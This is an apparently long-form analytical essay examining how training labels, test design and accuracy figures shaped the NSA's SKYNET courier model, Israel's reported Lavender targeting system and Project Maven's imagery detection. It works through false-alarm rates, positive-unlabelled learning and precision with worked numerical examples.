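"Anchory" appears to be a store of intelligence reports, though the slides don't define it. The team searched it for reports containing both the word "courier" and the code "S2I11", which resembles the office codes on the title slide. They extracted the phone numbers and kept the mobile numbers with "interesting" travel patterns. They did not say how many phones they added.

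A phone number can appear in a report about couriers because its owner is a courier, because the owner once called one, or because an analyst checked the owner and ruled them out. The slides don't describe anyone reading the reports to find out which reason applied. Even with that check, any errors in the reports would have carried over into the labels.

The travel filter probably made the errors less random. It would have removed a real courier who rarely travelled but kept a lorry driver whose number appeared in a report for some other reason. The model would then have learned a mixture of couriers' behaviour and whatever the team found interesting.

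Adding these phones cut the false-alarm rate by a factor of about 22 and raised the number of tasked phones in the top 100 from one to six. But the mean reciprocal rank fell from 1/9.9 to 1/14. This can happen because the mean reciprocal rank depends mostly on the top of the list. Moving one courier from second place to fourth lowers it more than moving another from 1,000th to 20th raises it. The team's closing slide listed the 0.008% false-alarm rate together with a mean reciprocal rank of about 1/10, although no setting achieved both.

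The lower false-alarm rate may reflect a real improvement in the model, since seven examples are very few and a larger set can teach a model more even if it has more labeling errors. The rate may also have fallen because the test became easier. The travel filter had already selected phones that stood out, so if the team counted some of them as couriers in the test, those would have been easier to find. The slides don't include enough information to tell which explanation is right.

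### From a percentage to a number of people

A false-alarm rate of 0.18% sounds tiny, but 0.18% of 55 million is 99,000. At 0.008%, the model would flag 4,400 innocent phones. (Some people carry more than one phone, so the number of people would be somewhat lower.) Precision also depends on how many real couriers there are, which nobody outside the agency knows. The numbers of couriers in this table are assumptions:

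| Assumed real couriers | Couriers found | Precision at 0.18% | Precision at 0.008% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0.005% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 50 | 0.05% | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.5% | 10% |

Even if there were a thousand couriers and the better setting were used, nine out of ten flagged phones would belong to people who were not couriers. I found no sign that anyone drew up a list of 99,000 or 4,400 phones. The team looked at the top 100 and the top 500, where precision could be higher or lower than these figures.

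The percentages are also uncertain because they rest on small counts. In a test with 100,000 random phones, 0.008% is eight phones. A true rate anywhere from about 3.5 to 16 per 100,000, or 1,900 to 8,700 phones nationwide, could easily produce that count by chance. The miss rate is much less certain because it rests on only seven couriers. If those seven were a random sample of all couriers, a threshold that the middle one just reaches might catch anywhere from 18% to 82% of the others. But the sample was probably not random, because it consisted of couriers somebody had managed to identify.

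Assuming that random phones are innocent causes little error in this test. If there were 1,000 couriers among the 55 million phones, a random 100,000 would contain about two. At a 50% miss rate, the model would flag one of them, and the team would wrongly count it as a false alarm. One extra false alarm makes no difference when the total is 180, but it matters slightly when the total is eight, and it makes the model look worse than it is.

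A bigger problem is that random phones are mostly easy to classify, because few of their owners travel like couriers. A low average false-alarm rate can therefore hide a high rate among those who do. Suppose, for illustration, that 100,000 people regularly travel between Peshawar and Lahore and that all 4,400 false alarms fall on them. Their false-alarm rate would be 4.4%, which is 550 times the average. To measure the rate among such travellers, the team would have needed a test set of lorry drivers, traders and reporters whose innocence somebody had checked.

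### Checking the model against existing suspicion

The team had no correct answers against which to check the run over all 55 million phones, so it counted how many of the highest-scoring phones the agency had already tasked. It found 21 in the top 500, compared with an average of 0.64 expected from random picks, and took this as a sign that it was on the right track.

Chance predicts less than one match, so luck can't explain 21. The model's ranking of phones does partly agree with the agency's earlier choices. The result for the forest trained only on the known couriers is much weaker. The team called it a sevenfold improvement over chance in the top 100, but it comes from a single phone.

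But agreeing with the agency's earlier choices doesn't show that the model was right, because the agency tasks phones for many reasons. If the chance figure covers all 55 million phones, it implies that about 70,000 of them were tasked, and these can't all have belonged to couriers for al-Qaeda's leaders. The part of the list that The Intercept could see included alleged members of al-Qaeda and the Taliban, as well as members of Pakistan's spy agency and someone identified only as "Sikh Extremist", and all of them counted in the model's favour.

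Analysts may also have tasked some phones for surveillance because of the same travel habits that the model scores. The model's scores would then match the analysts' choices even if those habits had nothing to do with carrying messages. Phones that appear in intelligence reports are also presumably more likely than others to be under surveillance. If the team left the Anchory phones in the list of 55 million, the model would have given high scores to phones labeled "courier" in its training data, and some of the 21 would be among them. It is unclear from the slides whether the team removed those phones.

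The other 479 phones in the top 500 were not tasked. The team reported that it had "discovered many untasked selectors with interesting travel patterns", rather than treating them as errors. Since a tasked phone counted as a success and an untasked one as a possible discovery, nothing in the top 500 could have counted against the model. To learn more, the agency would have had to identify the owners of a sample of those 479 phones.

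### Ahmad Zaidan

The highest-scoring phone among those that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore was listed as "PROB AHMED ZAIDAN", where "PROB" apparently means "probably". Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan was Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. His slide has a photograph, a number from a US watch list and three descriptions: member of al-Qaeda, member of the Muslim Brotherhood, works for Al Jazeera. The slide covers only phones that made that journey, although press accounts often describe him as the top result overall.

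Zaidan told The Intercept that he "absolutely" denied belonging to either organisation. He had interviewed bin Laden several times and received recordings from him for broadcast, which would explain his travels and contacts. In The Intercept's *Al Jazeera Journalist Responds to U.S. Labeling Him Al Qaeda* (2015), he said he had always published his interviews and the Americans could have asked him about them at any time. Letters from bin Laden's house in Abbottabad fit this account. In one, bin Laden told his deputies to get Zaidan's questions for a documentary but to stay out of the details of how he ran it.

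The evidence on whether Zaidan belonged to the Brotherhood is more mixed. In its report on his later appointment as media adviser to Syria's transitional president, Jordan Daily treated him as a former Brotherhood figure. That has no bearing on whether he belonged to al-Qaeda. The NSA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence declined to explain why he was on the watch list.

The model found only that Zaidan's phone moved like a courier's. It did not label him a member of al-Qaeda. That label seems to have come from an older file, because he already had a watch-list number. Nothing indicates that his phone was among the training examples. If the watch-list entry is false, the error is in a record that people read.

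Whether the high score was an error depends on what "courier" means. Zaidan was a reporter, so the score was wrong if the agency was looking for al-Qaeda's own messengers. But he did carry tapes from bin Laden to an audience, and an agency looking for people in touch with al-Qaeda's leaders might reasonably be interested in him. Phone records can show that two men make the same journeys, but not why.

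### Ball's criticism and the replies

In February 2016 the technology site Ars Technica asked Patrick Ball, a statistician and director of research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, to assess the slides. Ball objected that there were very few known terrorists to train and test the model on. According to Nextgov, he added that if the team had tested the model on the same records used to train it, "their assessment of the fit is completely bullshit". He told SC Magazine that a random forest is a good algorithm, but that the training data were insufficient and unrepresentative and the validation was inadequate.

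His point about the training data seems right to me on the slides' own figures, because seven phones are not a representative sample of couriers, whatever the algorithm. His point about reusing records is harder to judge. The team held out each courier phone before looking for it, so the criticism fails for the couriers. But the team trained on 100,000 random phones and tested on 100,000 random phones without saying whether they were the same ones. If they were, most trees in the random forest had already been trained on each phone with the label "not a courier", and the measured false-alarm rate would be far too low. The 99,000 and 4,400 figures would then be unreliable, and the true numbers would probably be higher.

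Defenders of the programme and some of its critics replied that the slides describe an experiment. The team called its results preliminary and wrote that much work remained. Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?*, which repeated Ball's criticism, pointed out that the agency could have improved the model or dropped it since then.

No public document connects a SKYNET score to a particular drone strike. Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, wasn't talking about this model when he said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata". Zaidan sued the US government, claiming that his SKYNET score had put him on a list of people to be killed. In *Zaidan v. Trump*, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia dismissed his claims because he had not plausibly shown that he was on such a list. The judge called the link "mere speculation" and noted that Zaidan had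 not alleged a strike on anyone SKYNET had identified. The court ruled on his allegations before either side had to produce evidence, so the ruling doesn't establish that no such strike took place.

emptywheel's *The Problem with Unidentified Drone Victims* (2015) raises a further worry: if scores did contribute to strikes, the CIA often would not have learned whom it had killed, so nobody could have corrected the model. That is a blogger's inference about a secret process, but it does identify a check that the slides lack.

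The most substantial of the replies is that humans reviewed the results. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* calls it much more likely that analysts used such scores alongside other intelligence than that they acted on them alone. The second NSA presentation supports this, as it lists the courier models as one tool among many and includes a "human in the loop" who evaluates and prioritises the travel reports.

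How much protection this gave depends on what the analysts could check. The same presentation tells them to study common routes, meeting places and shared contacts, repeat the procedure with any new phones they find, and compare the results with "other known and suspected selectors". Most of these checks rely on more phone data or on existing suspicions. An analyst who looked up Zaidan would have seen that he worked for Al Jazeera, which should have prompted a closer look. But the analyst would also have seen his watch-list entry, which agreed with the score.

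## Lavender: learning from a list of suspected militants

Lavender is an Israeli military system that, according to six intelligence officers, learned from a list of known militants in Gaza and searched the rest of the population for similar people. Its method resembles SKYNET's, but the SKYNET slides describe an experiment. The officers said their army used Lavender to choose thousands of men to bomb in the war that followed Hamas's attack on Israel on 7 October 2023. The Israeli military denies much of this.

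The evidence is also weaker than for SKYNET, where the agency's own slides leaked. Most of what the public knows about Lavender comes from those six officers, who spoke anonymously to the journalist Yuval Abraham for *‘Lavender’* (2024), published in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call. The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024) relied on the same six interviews, so it doesn't independently confirm their accounts. The 2026 documentary *Naza* presents soldiers' accounts of the army's methods, according to the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, but Abraham co-directed it. Anyone who counted articles about Lavender would overestimate the number of witnesses, much as the readers of Curveball's reports did.

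### The claims and the military's answers

The officers said that Lavender analysed surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It scored people on how likely they were to be active in the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. Commanders set a threshold, and anyone who scored above it became a potential target. The Israeli military (IDF) responded in written statements to the Guardian and +972.

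| Claim | Who made it | The military's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Almost everyone in Gaza had a score from 1 to 100 | Several officers | It has no AI system that tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist. Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence |
| Lavender marked up to 37,000 people | Four officers | This is not a list of confirmed operatives whom it may attack, and it has no kill list |
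| Officers spent about 20 seconds on a name and checked only that the target was a man | A senior officer, "B.", and others | Its directives require an analyst to examine each target independently |
| The training data included civil defence workers and staff of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry | One source who worked with the team that trained Lavender | No specific reply |
| Phones that had changed hands led to strikes on the wrong men | B. | No specific reply |
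| A check of several hundred names found 90% of them correct | Several officers | No specific reply |

"No specific reply" means that the military did not address the claim in its statement to the Guardian, which the newspaper published as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). The military opened the statement by calling some of the claims "baseless in fact", but did not say which.

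Part of the disagreement is about words. A database can hold a score for each person, and a list of unconfirmed targets can still work as a kill list if officers treat it as one. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the military doesn't appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) summarises a public explanation from June 2024, in which the military said that its data tools "do not generate orders for strikes". The officers also said that humans gave the orders, but with hardly any review.

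Outsiders can't settle the factual disagreement about review. The military cited its directives, which people sometimes break, while the officers described what they did during the first weeks of the war. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a British defence institute, concludes that nobody can fully judge the reported claims unless the military opens its systems to inspection.

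### A colonel's talk in 2023

Before the war, in a 2023 talk at Tel Aviv University, "Colonel Yoav" described a system of this kind that his unit had built. He commanded the data science and AI centre of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. According to Israel Defense's *IDF used artificial intelligence to expose Hamas commanders, says top IDF commander*, he said the system finds "dangerous people" from a list of people whom the military had already incriminated. It did in seconds what had once taken hundreds of investigators weeks. During the fighting in Gaza in May 2021, the unit's AI tools helped produce 200 new targets.

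The Jerusalem Post quotes the colonel as saying that the unit starts from "original subgroups", works out their close circle of personal connections, calculates relevant features and ranks the results. He added, in footage that Abraham obtained, that the unit sets a threshold and that "people of flesh and blood" make the decisions.

It is unclear whether the colonel's system was Lavender. It was in use in 2021, but Abraham's sources said that the army developed Lavender for the war that began in 2023. Even so, the talk is hard to reconcile with the military's statement that it doesn't use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives. They could both be true if the military had retired the earlier tool, or if it considers a ranked list of suspects an aid to the analyst and uses "identify" only for what the analyst does next.

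The method the colonel described is called positive-unlabelled learning. Rainer Rehak, a computer scientist who published a paper on Lavender with the lawyer Taylor Kate Woodcock in June 2026, also uses this term for Lavender's method.

### How to learn without negative examples

The SKYNET team had no list of people it knew to be innocent, so it treated random phones as negatives. *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Elkan and Noto, 2008) shows how this shortcut affects a model's scores and how to correct them. Elkan and Noto were working with a database of proteins that carry signals across cell membranes. Biologists had listed thousands of these proteins, but nobody had listed the proteins that don't belong in the database.

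The method assumes that everyone on the list is a militant, and that the list is a random sample of all militants, so that each has the same chance of being on it, whatever his features. Elkan and Noto call the second assumption "selected completely at random" and write c for that chance.

A person can then be on the list only by being a militant and being drawn, which gives

probability of being on the list = c × probability of being a militant.

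An engineer trains an ordinary model to tell listed people from everyone else, and its output estimates the left-hand side. Dividing by c gives the probability that the agency wants. Suppose that Gaza has 30,000 militants and the agency has listed 3,000 of them, so that c is 0.1. If 4% of the people with a certain pattern of calls are on the list, then 40% of the people with that pattern are militants. (These numbers are invented, as are those in the other worked examples below.)

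The agency doesn't know how many militants there are, so it has to estimate c, the share of them it has listed. Elkan and Noto prefer to hold back some of the listed people from training, run the model on them and average its scores. This works if the features leave no doubt about who is a militant. If the agency has listed one militant in ten, then nine out of ten people with the same features as a listed man are unlisted militants, and the model scores him at 0.1.

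If civilians share the militants' features, the method overestimates the probability that a person is a militant. Suppose that only half of the people who share the listed men's features are militants. The model gives the listed men an average score of 0.05, and the engineer concludes that c is 0.05, which is half its true value. The method then assigns a probability of 80% to people whose true probability is 40%.

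The method worked well in Elkan and Noto's experiment. They used 2,453 listed proteins and 4,906 unlisted ones. An earlier manual search had shown that 348 of the unlisted proteins belonged on the list. A model trained on the true answers classified 96.0% of the proteins correctly. One that treated every unlisted protein as a negative and then corrected the scores reached 95.0%. A third method reached 95.7% by counting each unlisted protein partly as a positive and partly as a negative, according to its score. The biologists hadn't chosen their proteins at random either, so the method can work even when its assumptions don't fully hold. But they had already listed 88% of the positives in the experiment, and it didn't test what happens when positives try to stay off the list, as militants do.

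Like other class-conditional noise, this noise does not change the order of the scores, so an agency that only wants a ranking can skip the correction. The 1-to-100 score with a movable threshold that the officers described is such a use. The ranking still depends on both assumptions.

### Why known militants are not a random draw

In *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (2018), Bekker and Davis call the random-draw assumption very strong. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018) gives the usual reason it fails, which is that the labelled examples are often the ones that were easier to obtain or more obviously positive.

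Agencies learn of militants by tapping their phones, capturing them or getting their names from informants, so a fighter who never discusses his work by phone is less likely to be on the list than one who does. B. told Abraham that Israel did not routinely track junior operatives before the war, and that it wanted Lavender to find them. If the training list came mainly from people Israel had tracked, the engineers were looking for junior operatives by their resemblance to more senior ones. This is an inference, because nobody has published the list.

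When the chance of being listed varies, c in the formula varies with it. Suppose that 10,000 of the 30,000 militants talk freely by phone, and the agency has listed 2,700 of those 10,000. The other 20,000 are careful, and the agency has listed 300 of them. Overall, it has still listed one militant in ten.

| Phone habits | People with these habits | Militants among them | On the list | Probability after dividing by 0.1 |
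|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkative | 100,000 | 10% | 2.7% | 27% |
| Careful | 40,000 | 50% | 0.75% | 7.5% |

The model ranks the talkative people above the careful ones, although the talkative people are only a fifth as likely to be militants. Most of the people it wrongly flags will be civilians whose calls resemble those of the fighters who got caught. A test on held-back names from the list would not reveal the problem, because nine in ten of those names are talkative men.

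The agency could divide each group's score by that group's rate, but it would need to know how many militants of each kind it had failed to find. Bekker and Davis propose a weaker assumption than a completely random draw. The agency has some relevant knowledge because it knows whom it decided to wiretap, but it doesn't know whom it would have found by wiretapping other people.

War also changes how everybody else behaves. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, which Abraham quotes and which doesn't name Lavender, suggests features such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. Families displaced by bombing also change phones and addresses. If the engineers trained the model on peacetime behaviour, it would score many of these families as if they were hiding. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli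 military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations, but it did not have full access to Lavender's inputs.

### Civil defence workers on the list

Elkan and Noto's other assumption, that nobody on the list is a false positive, conflicts with what one of Abraham's sources said about Lavender. The source, who had worked with the data science team that trained it, said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers, whose job is to fight fires and dig people out of rubble. The team also trained Lavender on data from employees of the Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not regard as militants.

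That is one person's account, and the Guardian wrote that the published testimony lacks details about the specific kinds of data used in training. Nobody has said how many such workers were on the list. But the labels would be false by the military's published standard. Its statement to the Guardian defines a lawful target as a member of an organised armed group or a person who takes a direct part in hostilities, and a rescue worker on the government payroll is not automatically either.

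A small share of such labels can have a large effect. In a hypothetical population of one million, 3% are militants and 1% are civil defence workers. The positive list has 1,000 names, 80% of them militants and 20% civil defence workers. The model can perfectly distinguish the two groups from each other, and from everyone else, by their behaviour.

| Group | People | On the list | Share of the group on the list | Score relative to militants |
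|---|---|---|---|---|
| Militants | 30,000 | 800 | 2.67% | 100% |
| Civil defence workers | 10,000 | 200 | 2.00% | 75% |
| Everyone else | 960,000 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The model estimates how likely a person is to be on the list, given their behaviour, so its scores follow the fourth column. Dividing each group's share of the list by its share of the population gives the same comparison, with 26.7 for militants (0.8/0.03) and 20 for civil defence workers (0.2/0.01). The workers therefore score 75% as high as the militants, even though four fifths of the list is correct.

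Civil defence workers score so high because their group is small enough that 200 wrong labels cover a noticeable share of it. If they were only 0.5% of the population, the same 200 labels would give a ratio of 40, and the model would rank them above the militants.

At a threshold of 80% of the top score, the model flags 30,000 people, all of them militants. At 70%, it also flags every civil defence worker, and precision drops to 75%. Of the 10,000 workers, 9,800 had never been on any list. B. described the army lowering its threshold in the same way. On days without enough targets, he said, "we attacked at a lower threshold". He also said that when the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the machine started flagging civil defence personnel and police officers.

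His recollection is consistent with the claim about the training data but doesn't prove it. The behaviour of militants and civilians overlaps more in reality than in the illustration, and the officers said that Lavender sometimes flagged police and civil defence workers because they communicated in ways similar to militants. A model trained on an accurate list could make the same mistake. The military could test whether the training data contributed by removing such workers from the training list, retraining the model and measuring how far the scores of other civil defence workers fell.

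### Phones that changed hands

B. instead attributed most of Lavender's mistakes to phones changing hands. A Hamas member would give his phone to his son, his older brother or "just a random man", and the army would bomb the new owner at home with his family. "This happened often," B. said. Another source said that people in Gaza change phones all the time during war, so no automatic system can reliably tell which number belongs to whom.

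This is an error in a record that officers read, like the one that probably caused the Takhar strike. The model could score a phone's history correctly and the officer would still attack the wrong person, because the entry linking the phone to its owner was out of date. Cleaning the training list would not prevent this, since somebody would have to find out who was holding the phone that day.

If the officers described the review accurately, it could catch only some of these cases. They listened for whether the voice was male or female, reasoning that neither group has women in its military wing. This check would spare a wife who had been given her husband's phone, but not a son or brother who had been given it.

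### What "90% accuracy" can mean

About two weeks into the war, the officers said, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected. They found Lavender 90% accurate in identifying affiliation with Hamas. Until then the army had used Lavender only as an auxiliary tool. After the check, the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists.

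The figure should be read as precision, since the staff drew the sample from people the system had selected. Ordinary accuracy would be a useless measure here, because in a population with 3% militants, a model that called everybody a civilian would be 97% accurate.

The sample was large enough to give a fairly stable estimate of precision. If the staff checked 300 names and found 270 correct, the true precision could plausibly be anywhere from 86% to 93%. At 90% precision, a list of 37,000 names would include 3,700 wrong ones, with a plausible range of about 2,600 to 5,100. Checking 500 names would have narrowed that range only to about 2,800 to 4,800.

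A system like this could have a precision of 90%. If it wrongly flagged 3,700 of the roughly 2.25 million Gaza residents who aren't militants, its false-alarm rate would be 0.16%, close to the 0.18% the NSA measured for one of its SKYNET models. Precision can be far higher in Gaza because militants are a much larger share of its population than al-Qaeda couriers are of Pakistan's.

The definition of a correct answer is a bigger problem than the size of the sample. Abraham describes the check as measuring "affiliation with Hamas", but elsewhere takes the result to mean that 10% of the targets did not belong to its military wing. The two are different because Hamas also governed Gaza and employed police officers and rescue workers. One of Abraham's sources called the boundary vague and asked whether someone who helps Hamas without a salary, or who has left it, counts as an operative.

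In the illustration with the lower threshold, a random sample of 300 flagged people would contain about 225 militants and 75 civil defence workers. Staff who counted only militants as correct would report a precision of 75%, while staff who used the list builders' loose definition would also count the civil defence workers and report 100%.

If the real check worked this way, and a fifth of the people it counted as correct were police, rescue workers or other employees outside the military wing, then 72% of the flagged people would be militants. About 10,400 of the 37,000 names would be wrong, instead of 3,700. Nobody outside the military knows how many such people there were, if any.

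There is weak evidence that the definition was broad. The Guardian gives pre-war US and Israeli estimates of 25,000 to 30,000 members for Hamas's military wing. If 90% of Lavender's 37,000 names were correct, it correctly identified 33,300 people. Even if they included every member of the military wing, thousands of them would have been outside it. Those people could have belonged to Islamic Jihad, or the estimates may have been too low.

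The result also applies only to the threshold in use when the staff did the check. Suppose the army started with 20,000 names at 90% precision, then lowered the threshold and added 17,000 people, of whom 60% were militants. Precision over the whole list would fall to 76%. The officers said the number of names changed all the time but didn't mention a new check each time the threshold moved.

The voice checks could have provided a continuous warning of errors in the list, but no officer said that anybody counted the women they found. The officers assumed that a woman on the list was a mistake, so the number of women gave a minimum number of errors. If 4 in every 100 names turned out to be women, at least 4% of the names were wrong, and any errors among the men would add to that. A sudden increase after a change of threshold would have been a reason to stop.

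B. defended the statistical approach, saying he trusted it more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and that "the machine did it coldly". He has a point, since human analysts also make mistakes and nobody has published their error rate. Another source said the army accepted the margin of error because there was no time in wartime to investigate every junior militant. But an officer can't tell from an average error rate whether a particular person was wrongly listed, and according to the officers the protocol was to go ahead because the list was "statistically" fine. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that AI made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. The 90% figure could help create that impression, although no one outside the military has audited it.

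### A database of 47,653 names

In August 2025, +972, Local Call and the Guardian reported on another list. +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* describes a classified database that Israel's Military Intelligence Directorate runs. The database lists 47,653 Palestinians whom the directorate considers active in the military wings of Hamas (34,973) and Islamic Jihad (12,702), with a few people counted under both. As of May 2025, the directorate listed about 8,900 of them as dead or "probably dead", including 7,330 whose deaths it considered certain.

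Intelligence sources told the reporters that the names come from the groups' own internal documents, which the army had captured. The reporters could not verify this, and they obtained only the totals, not the names. If the sources are right, these labels are better founded than labels based on resemblance to a known militant, because somebody in Hamas or Islamic Jihad wrote the name down. They can still be wrong, since a membership roll may include people who have left, and two men in Gaza may share a name.

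The military confirmed that the database exists. In its first response to questions in late July, it did not dispute the figures. Three weeks later, after the Guardian asked about the same data, the military said it wanted to "rephrase" its answer and called the figures incorrect without explaining why. A spokesperson did not immediately explain the change.

Some of the army's other casualty counts had a much weaker basis. According to +972, officers in the field reported how many "terrorists" their units had killed, and the army's Southern Command used such reports, without a list of names, to estimate that 17,000 militants had been killed. One battalion in Rafah reported killing about 100 terrorists, but an officer who served in it testified that all but two of these people were unarmed. An intelligence source who had accompanied troops said that people "are promoted to the rank of terrorist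 after their death". An engineer who used those reports as positive examples would train a model on the behaviour of whoever the soldiers had shot. There is no public evidence that anyone did this.

The 83% in the headline also has a positive-unlabelled problem, because the reporters compared the 8,900 names with a death toll of 53,000 and counted everyone else as a civilian. Their sources said the true number of dead militants was probably higher, because the database leaves out fighters whom the army could not identify by name. The reporters also noted that the death toll is probably too low, which could push the civilian share back up.

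No published evidence establishes how this database relates to Lavender. The army might have used some of the names to train Lavender, Lavender might have contributed names to the database, or the two might be unrelated. The relationship affects whether one can be used to check the other. If the army obtained the captured documents after engineers had trained Lavender, and Lavender's output never entered the database, the military could count how many of the people Lavender marked in October 2023 appear in the groups' own records. If either list was used to build the other, a high number of matches would prove very little about Lavender's accuracy.

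## Project Maven and battlefield imagery: labels made by looking

A trained person can usually tell from a photograph whether a vehicle is a tank, but nobody can tell from one whether a man belongs to Hamas. Image labels should therefore be easier to get right than labels such as "militant" or "courier", and easier to check, because a second person can look at the same picture.

The best-known military programme built on such labels is Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in drone video. According to NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial pictures for the US government, took over the imagery side in January 2023. (Maven Smart System, the planning software that US forces have used against Iran, grew out of the same project.)

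Much of what the public knows about Maven comes from Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who published a book about it in 2026. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, notes that Maven's budget is classified and that the project has been exempt from freedom-of-information requests for years. He praises Manson's even-handedness but adds that readers might wonder whether she sometimes got a curated view. Reviews of the book and interviews with her do not independently confirm her findings.

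### What a box teaches

An object detector takes an image and returns a set of boxes, each with a class and a score. To train one, engineers need images in which somebody has drawn a box around every object of interest and picked its class. Engineers commonly decide whether the model's box matches the annotator's by calculating

overlap = area that both boxes cover ÷ area that at least one of them covers,

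and accepting anything above a threshold such as 0.5.

Suppose an annotator draws a square box around a truck but places it three pixels too far to the right and three too low. If the truck is 100 pixels across, as it might be in video from a low-flying drone, the overlap with the correct box is 0.89 and the error does no harm. If the truck is 10 pixels across in a satellite picture, the overlap is 0.32, and a model that put its box in exactly the right place would be marked wrong.

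Everything outside the boxes counts as background. An annotator who overlooks a truck therefore creates a false label, and the detector learns that this patch of ground contains no truck. A supervisor who checks the finished boxes won't find the mistake because the truck has no box.

People sometimes miss things when they review imagery. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Manson's book, describes an analyst who took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view just before a drone strike. Maven's software found him in less than a second when the team ran it on the same video. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that an algorithm in Somalia picked out a person hiding in the bushes whom no human had spotted.

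A model can do better than the people who labelled its training images if they missed objects roughly at random, because the boxes they drew outweigh the ones they forgot. But if they missed a man in the bushes and the model found him, a test against their labels would count the correct detection as a false alarm.

### Who draws the boxes

At first, the annotators were anonymous online workers. The Intercept (2019) obtained emails about an October 2017 labelling job, from when Google was working on Maven. Google sent overhead images and instructions to CrowdFlower, a company that splits work into tiny tasks and offers them to people around the world. The workers' labels helped Google's software tell buildings, trees and other objects apart. Sites of this kind pay as little as $1 an hour. A CrowdFlower account executive said the workers did not know they were working for Google or the military.

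A worker who doesn't know the purpose of the work can still outline a building, but will find it harder to tell an army lorry from a farmer's, or to know which of the two possible mistakes is worse. Workers depend on the written instructions, and the results improved over the following month as Google's engineers wrote better ones. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists describes the whole project as repeated cycles of labelling, model-building and user feedback. These cycles let a team correct a bad labelling rule quickly, but the boxes drawn under the old rule stay in the dataset unless somebody redraws them.

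The Intercept's article doesn't say how many workers saw each image or how Google settled disagreements. A common safeguard is to show each image to several people and take the majority answer. If three annotators are each wrong 10% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time, but this rises to 10% if all three are wrong about the same images. Shared mistakes are likely when the picture is misleading, as with a vehicle half hidden by a tree.

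In September 2025 NGA awarded the startup Enabled Intelligence a data-labelling contract called Sequoia, worth up to $708.3 million. The contract runs for three years with an option for four more, according to Washington Technology's *Enabled Intelligence books $708M data labeling contract* (2025). Breaking Defense reported that NGA officials called it the US government's largest AI labelling project to date. NGA intends the labels for Maven and other programmes in the agency and the Defense Department.

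The amount of data explains the price of the labels. Wikipedia's article on *Project Maven* describes a training set of at least 4 million images labelled by humans, and training a single algorithm might take 10,000, according to *Point, click, destroy*. A single supplier can label all of them by the same rules, so models from different programmes would use the same definition of a "launcher". But if the supplier's rule were wrong, every programme that bought the labels would get the same error, and agreement between their models would not be evidence that any of them was right.

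The agency also accredits finished models. MeriTalk reported that the agency had written formal evaluation criteria and a standard model card, a short document describing a model, and had accredited two models, one of them part of Maven. In 2026 the agency invited companies to submit their computer-vision models for a 90-day validation, according to ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* (2026). Firms that pass could have an advantage in competing for contracts.

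An accreditation is less reliable if the test labels share the mistakes of the training labels. A harder and more useful test would use images of places where someone on the ground had recorded what was parked there.

NGA's planned common platform for managing labels, models and detections could also help. If it recorded which labels went into each model, the agency could trace a bad label to every model trained on it. Nobody could trace the fabricated reports on Iraq in a similar way.

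### Maven's recognition rates

The most quoted figures on Maven's accuracy date from 2024. Nordot credits them to Bloomberg: soldiers identified a tank correctly 84% of the time, Maven's software about 60% of the time, and the software's rate fell to 30% in snow. These describe the models of that period. Here they are with the other published figures:

| Setting | Figure | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|
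| First combat trials, after a week | About 80% accuracy on people, vehicles and building types | Trajectory Magazine, citing Defense One |
| Early use in Somalia | More than half of detections wrong | Kraus, on Manson's book |
| Afghanistan | 70% success | *Point, click, destroy*, on Manson's book |
| Philippines | 30% success | *Point, click, destroy*, on Manson's book |
| Tanks, reported in 2024 | About 60%, or 30% in snow | Nordot, citing Bloomberg |
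| Ukraine, long after deployment | Ten wrong detections per square kilometre | *Point, click, destroy*, on Manson's book |

The 80% figure from Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* and Kraus's account of the early detections may measure different things, which would explain why they seem to contradict each other. If a model finds 80 of 100 vehicles and also draws 100 boxes around rocks and shadows, it has recognised 80% of the vehicles, but 56% of its detections are wrong.

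The same problem affects the comparison with soldiers. A model that recognises 60% of tanks sounds like a somewhat weaker analyst. But suppose that it searches 500 square kilometres containing 100 vehicles and makes ten false detections in each square kilometre. It will find 60 vehicles and draw 5,000 wrong boxes, so its precision will be 1.2%. (The 60% and the ten false detections may not come from the same models, so this is an illustration.)

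Newer official statements mostly concern quantity. Frank Whitworth, as director of NGA, said that computer vision had helped analysts sort through 40% more imagery in a year, according to Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA’s Whitworth Says*. The agency claims "high accuracy" on its web page. Analysts can get through more pictures without the detections becoming more correct, so the 40% can't replace a newer recognition rate. SCSP's *Sensing the Threat 2026* (2026) criticises US agencies for still relying mainly on people to analyse pictures.

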